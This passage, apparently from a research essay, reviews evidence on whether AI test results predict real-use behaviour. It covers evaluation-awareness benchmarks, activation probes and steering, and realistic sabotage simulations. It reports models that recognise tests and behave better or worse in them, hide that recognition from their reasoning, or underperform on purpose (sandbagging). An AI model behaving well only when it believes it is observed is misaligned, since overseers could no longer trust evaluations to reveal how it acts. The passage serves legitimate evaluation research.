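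METR (2026) repeated the trial with the much-improved models of late 2025. In roughly the same period, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9%. Developers who had taken part in the first trial now needed 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers needed 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference, and both estimated time savings are smaller than one might expect from a tool that solves four out of five benchmark problems.

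The true benefit was probably larger. Some developers declined to take part or kept some tasks out of the trial, presumably because they didn't want to work without AI. The trial would then have missed the people and tasks that AI helps most. In a progress report, METR (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial has become unreliable.

In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Such self-reports deserve some scepticism, because the developers in the first trial were also sure that AI had helped them. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest increase in the value of their work of any group in the survey.

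## From observed to unobserved behaviour

Testers can record only what a system does during a test. Anyone who wants to know how it will behave next month, when nobody is scoring it, has to infer this from the record. That inference can be wrong even if the test covers the right tasks and every score is accurate.

Suppose a company wants a model to handle refunds. The model may be consistent, which means that it follows the refund rules everywhere, or conditional, which means that it follows them only when it recognises a test. The company thinks the model is nine times as likely to be consistent as conditional. It then runs a test, and the model makes no mistakes. By Bayes' rule:

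new odds = old odds × (probability of a clean test if consistent / probability of a clean test if conditional)

Either kind of model is certain to produce a clean test, so the fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1, even after a thousand more clean tests. The tests are strong evidence against a model that breaks the rules everywhere, which is often what the company most needs to rule out. But they can't distinguish between the two remaining hypotheses, just as games against strong opponents couldn't distinguish engine A from engine C.

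To change the odds, the company needs either an observation that one kind of model is more likely to produce than the other or a better estimate of the starting odds. A conditional model must be able to distinguish tests from real use and must behave differently in the two, and researchers have investigated both the ability and the behaviour.

### Three hundred clean trials

If the company can rule out a conditional model, ordinary statistics works well. A model that fails in a share *p* of cases has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ of passing *n* independent trials without a failure. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 trials, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. After 300 clean trials, the company can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after *n* clean trials is about 3/*n*.

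The limit applies to real use only if real cases come from the same distribution as the trials and the model can't tell the two apart. Suppose the model recognises a share *r* of the trials as tests and never fails in those. Only the other trials can reveal a failure, so 300 trials without a failure limit *p* × (1 − *r*), rather than *p*, to 1%. A model that recognises 95% of the trials could therefore fail in up to 20% of real cases, and if it recognises 99%, the trials rule out almost no value of *p*.

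In the imitation game, the models did not have to recognise that they were being tested, because Jones and Bergen's prompts told them they were in a Turing test. This is acceptable in a measure of what the models can do, since a model has to know the goal to pursue it. But the win rates are poor evidence of how human the models seem to people in ordinary use, or of how often they would claim to be human if nobody asked them to.

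Legg and Hutter's sum covers every computable environment, whether or not anybody is testing the agent in it. If an agent did well only where its observations revealed a test, its low rewards elsewhere would lower its universal intelligence. An estimate such as the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient includes only environments that a tester has run. This restriction hardly mattered for the simple learning programs that Legg and Veness tested, which had no information about testing. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about benchmarks, so a tester can't assume that its average reward in tests will hold elsewhere.

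### Whether models can tell

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), they asked nine leading models to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources as one or the other. They scored the models by AUROC, on which guessing gets 0.5 and perfect discrimination gets 1. The best score was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model worked as an agent, using tools over many steps.

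*EvalDetectBench* updates this experiment with 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each transcript, a model answers up to five questions, such as whether someone needed the output or was only scoring it. *EvalDetectBench* chooses the questions separately for each model, because the fixed set from 2025 underestimated some models by as much as 0.08. The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of the three large companies did better than its predecessors.

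Whether a model appears to recognise a test depends partly on the question it is asked. When asked about the motivation behind transcripts from two benchmarks of realistic work, GPT-5.4 almost never answered that someone was measuring its performance. When asked where the same transcripts came from, it identified them as tests about 90% of the time or more. Both answers are reasonable, since a benchmark can contain a practical task.

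The writing style of the model in the transcript also affects the result. When six models rated real conversations from all six, every one rated those with Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like. If the tests in a study come from one model and the real conversations from another, a judge could distinguish tests from conversations partly by the differences between the two models. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues correct for this, though only approximately.

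Smaller open models are much weaker at the task. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 of them on 500 chat transcripts from the 2025 collection. Only 24 of the models did better than chance, and the best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, raised scores by 0.05 to 0.17. Making a model ten times larger raised them by only about 0.07, and letting it reason before answering made no reliable difference.

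Much of this ability depends on the prompt's format. Nayan and colleagues also used 5,733 prompts that varied format and purpose independently, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some tests looked like casual messages. The best score fell to 0.622. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 0.644 to 0.491, because it classified nearly everything in benchmark format as a test, including the real requests.

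The inference can fail even if the model doesn't understand that it is being tested. If it has learned to be especially careful with exam-style questions, and real users seldom ask them, its test results will be misleading.

Standard tests often have this format. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared real ChatGPT conversations with a range of tests that OpenAI uses before releasing a model. Some of these tests measure capability, and others measure alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. GPT-5.2 produced all the transcripts, and separate copies of it judged them.

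| | Real use | Standard tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge classifies the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Model's reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Model's reasoning considers how others oversee or score it | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

The judges relied mainly on obvious clues, such as an exam question or a request for a file called "solution.py". If a model recognised 98.9% of its tests and behaved perfectly in all of those, 300 clean trials would be compatible with failure in 90% of real cases. This is a worst case, because a judge that sees the finished transcript and has been asked whether it is a test may detect more than the model did while working.

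### Recognising, saying and acting

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising an evaluation, verbalising that recognition and acting on it, and researchers need different evidence for each. The first can happen without the other two, as when a shop assistant realises that a customer is an inspector but says nothing and serves her as he would anyone else.

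Studies usually measure whether a model says it recognises a test by having another model read its written reasoning. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) instructed the judging model to ignore stock phrases such as "I'll help with this task" and to count only clear signs that the model doubted the request reflected a genuine need. This method can't detect recognition that the model leaves out of its written reasoning.

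*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results for two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. When AISI's researchers asked after each interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Yet the share of interactions in which the model mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. Someone who looked only at unprompted mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

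Researchers can also look for recognition inside a model by examining its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, did this for six open models with between 7 and 49 billion parameters. They averaged the differences in activations between 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to "a real user" or "an AI evaluator". The average gives a direction, and they can measure how far the activations for any other prompt lie along it.

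In every model, at the layer where it worked best, the direction separated real conversations from honesty-benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7, which a random direction did not achieve. However, the models rarely mentioned the difference. The judge found no sign of stated awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's 3,000 answers. The internal signal also barely predicted which answers would contain such a statement, with a rank correlation of at most 0.19.

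This is good evidence that models' statements are a poor guide to their internal representations. It is weaker evidence that the signal represents being tested, because real chats differ from benchmark questions in format as well as purpose, and Heidari and colleagues did not separate the two as Nayan and colleagues did. The signal also has no fixed location. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* examined 11 models and found that in two of the three families, the signal is easiest to read in late layers of small models and early layers of large ones.

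Researchers commonly discard the runs in which a model mentions a test and check whether the result changes. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) did this in a study of 15 models, 11 of which mentioned a test in fewer than 5% of runs under every condition, and the main result held. This precaution takes little effort and is worthwhile, but it leaves in any runs in which the model detected a possible test without mentioning it.

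### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The simplest experiment is to tell a model that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) measures how far models' own values bias their answers. When each prompt began with a statement that it was part of an evaluation, the bias fell greatly in almost all the models tested. Without that statement, most models showed little sign of suspecting a test. Testing the models only with the statement included would therefore have missed much of the bias.

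Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests in several versions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when the prompt stated that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when it stated that the situation was real. Because the last two rates differ by only one percentage point, the drop under grading does not by itself show that the models were behaving well for the examiner's benefit. Some individual models changed much more. One of these two statements lowered one model's compliance by as much as 44 points, and calling the situation hypothetical raised another's by 30.

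Other studies use statements that models make unprompted. Bharadwaj summarises work by AISI and the research company Goodfire, which found that newer open models mention being tested more often and that this makes them look safer than they are. A link between such remarks and safer behaviour is hard to interpret, because an implausible scenario might cause both.

Editing the model's reasoning avoids this problem, since the scenario stays the same. Donnelly and colleagues cite two studies with conflicting results. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model took covert actions, while Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models.

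The conflict may be smaller than it looks. Deleting the sentence "this is probably a test" may leave the recognition that produced it in the model's activations, where it could still influence the answer. A small effect from the deletion would then show that stating the recognition matters little, but recognising the test could still have a large effect. The studies also used different models and tasks, and nobody has shown that the effect should be the same for all of them.

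Some effects may also cancel out. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) distinguishes two suspicions a model can have. If it concludes that its surroundings are simulated, it may take harmful actions that it would avoid in reality, because they have no consequences, and the test would overestimate misbehaviour. If it concludes that someone is testing its alignment, it may avoid harmful actions that it would otherwise take, and the test would underestimate misbehaviour. Most of the models in that study considered, in a majority of their runs, whether services such as GitHub were simulated, so the first bias is not merely theoretical.

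Recognising a test evidently changes behaviour in some models on some tasks, with effects ranging from almost nothing to tens of percentage points. When Nayan and colleagues compared their measures of awareness across models, only one of 15 correlations was statistically significant, a strong negative one (−0.79) between how well models recognised tests and how well they resisted changes in how a request was framed. Because the other measures were only weakly related, they conclude that no single awareness score reliably indicates how safely a model will behave in real use. Recognition can also stop a test altogether. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

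### Deliberate underperformance

Most of these studies concern models that might behave better in a test than elsewhere, but a model might also do worse on purpose. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a briefing for policymakers, lists both as consequences of recognising tests and calls the second "sandbagging". Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite experiments published by van der Weij and colleagues in 2025 showing that language models can underperform strategically. Showing that models can do this doesn't establish how often they do it unprompted.

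If a model succeeds at a task without cheating or remembering the answer, it has the capability, because a model can't prove a hard theorem by accident. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the capability or may have it and not use it. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, a failure is informative only if the model "tried".

Suppose that capable models pass a certain test 90% of the time when they try, and incapable models pass it 1% of the time. If every capable model tries, a pass multiplies the odds of capability by 90, and a failure divides them by about 10. Now suppose that half of the capable models would deliberately fail. A pass is still strong evidence, multiplying the odds by 45, but a failure divides them by only 1.8.

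This matters most when somebody wants to show that a model can't do something, such as help with a dangerous task. It matters much less for the argument that general AI has arrived, because that argument rests on successes. A low score in the imitation game is also ambiguous, since a model may lose just by truthfully saying that it is an AI.

The studies of recognition also test a capability, so the same doubt applies to them. A model that scores 0.76 on *EvalDetectBench* can tell tests from real use at least that well. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit on what models would notice without being asked, but they acknowledge that this assumes honest answers, an assumption that neither they nor earlier researchers have checked.

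A detailed profile of a model's abilities can sometimes give reason to suspect that its score doesn't reflect them. If Zhou and colleagues' ratings predict that a model will almost certainly answer a set of easy questions correctly, and it gets most of them wrong, something other than difficulty must be responsible. We couldn't tell from the profile whether the model deliberately underperformed, misunderstood an instruction or refused to answer.

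### More realistic tests

Evaluators can strengthen the inference from tests to real use by making the tests harder for models to recognise. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether models working as research assistants inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. They copied the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and had another model play the user and supply the results of each command.

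To check how realistic the simulation was, the researchers used it to run tasks taken from their colleagues' use of Claude Code. They then showed models a real transcript and a simulated one and asked which was the test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than guessing. However, models could recognise the sabotage scenarios as tests, often because the situation was unusually sensitive.

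Souly and colleagues therefore separate suspicion that comes from the environment, such as an implausible reply from a tool, from suspicion that comes from the task. Better simulation can reduce only the first kind. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* also found that awareness depended on how plausible the task was rather than how realistic the scenario was. Suspicion caused by the task need not make a test misleading, because a model that suspects a test whenever someone gives it a sensitive task will also suspect one in real use, and will presumably behave the same way. This holds only if people do give models such tasks in real use and nothing else lets the model distinguish the test from real use.

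Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, which included GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. An automated judge flagged a few cases, but the ones people reviewed were false alarms. The researchers call this initial evidence and point out that a model might commit sabotage only when it was highly confident that nobody would catch it. Because the simulation was realistic, the result is more informative than the same result on an obvious test, but the simulation covered a limited set of scenarios.

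### Comparison with real use

Williams and colleagues go further by building the test from real conversations. They cut off a conversation between a user and an earlier model after one of the user's messages, then have the new model write the next reply. On all three measures of awareness in the table above, the rates in these tests were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

The method also produces forecasts that the researchers can check after release. For GPT-5.4, they predicted the frequency of 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at measurements from real use. They also reconstructed forecasts for earlier releases. When the frequency of a behaviour changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For some kinds of misbehaviour, the researchers could compare the method with prompts chosen because earlier models had failed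 on them. On these, the method's forecasts were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for forecasts based on the chosen prompts.

Predicting the exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. Its worst error was in predicting how often the model would use a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the test software and the product software, which they could in principle remove.

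Comparing forecasts with real use partly avoids the odds argument, because a conditional model would do better in the test than in the product. But the comparison comes only after release, and it detects only misbehaviour that an automated judge can recognise. It also misses rare events, since a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. By the 3/*n* rule, a million conversations without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at about three in a million, which could still mean many failures a day in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

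Replacing the last reply doesn't make a conversation entirely natural for the new model. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that even when they replaced the last nine messages, ratings of the conversations as test-like still depended on which model had written the original.

### Changing the internal signal

If researchers can find the direction in a model's activations that corresponds to being tested, they can push the activations the other way during a test, which they call steering. A consistent model should still behave well, but a conditional one should behave as it would in real use. If steering would expose a conditional model half of the time, good behaviour under steering doubles the odds that the refund model is consistent, from 9:1 to 18:1. Repeating the experiment with the same direction would add much less evidence, because if steering fails to expose a particular conditional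 model once, it will probably fail again.

The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how Anthropic did something like this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppressing internal features that had become more prominent during alignment training. Suppressing a feature associated with fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests much less often and misbehave more. Some of its good behaviour in tests therefore seems to have depended on noticing that they were artificial. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Donnelly and colleagues report that steering also shifted safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the shift varied between models.

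Steering can damage a model in other ways, so misbehaviour under steering doesn't prove that the model is conditional. Heidari and colleagues found that strong steering made one model return empty answers at some layers. A feature for "fake content" may also be useful in real use, for example by making a model wary of fraud. Researchers can check for general damage by steering in random directions as well. When Nayan and colleagues did this, only the direction for evaluation changed the model's behaviour on three other tasks.

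### Models with a known difference

Researchers can't easily judge a method for detecting conditional behaviour on ordinary models, because they don't know which ones behave conditionally. They can instead train a model to have a known difference and see whether the method finds it. Donnelly and colleagues describe one such model, which Hua and colleagues trained to add optional notes called type hints to its code during evaluations but not in real use. Steering the model towards real use made it add fewer type hints, so steering can work, at least on a difference that researchers trained in.

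Donnelly and colleagues built a harder case by training an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. The sign appeared in 99.7% of its answers to a multiple-choice knowledge exam and 14.8% of its answers to real users. It appeared in only 5.0% of its answers to a set of harmful requests, but in 94.3% when the model was told in its instructions that it was being evaluated.

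They then checked whether existing methods could predict the sign from the model's activations before it appeared. They tried ten probes of the kind Heidari and colleagues used and two other families of methods, but none was consistently better than chance. This is a reason not to trust an internal reading that shows no awareness. The unusual training might partly explain the failure, since the sign may have become a habitual response to exam questions instead of a report of what the model believes. But the clues were conspicuous, so real cases could well be harder.

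Comparing models with a known difference in training can also reveal that their behaviour depends on a condition unrelated to testing. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With up to three quarters of the advice harmful, the model's answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on good advice. When Kaplan switched off the reasoning that normally came before each answer, the same model became steadily more self-interested and more willing to help with harmful requests as the share of harmful advice rose.

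Kaplan checked his method by comparing two samples from an unchanged model and found no difference. He also states how large a change could have gone undetected wherever he found none. The questions that looked most like a test showed as much change as the others, so recognition of the test probably doesn't explain the result. The change appeared with reasoning turned off, which companies often do to save money. A tester who used only the default setting would have found no change and wrongly forecast the model's behaviour. Kaplan recommends testing models both with and without reasoning.
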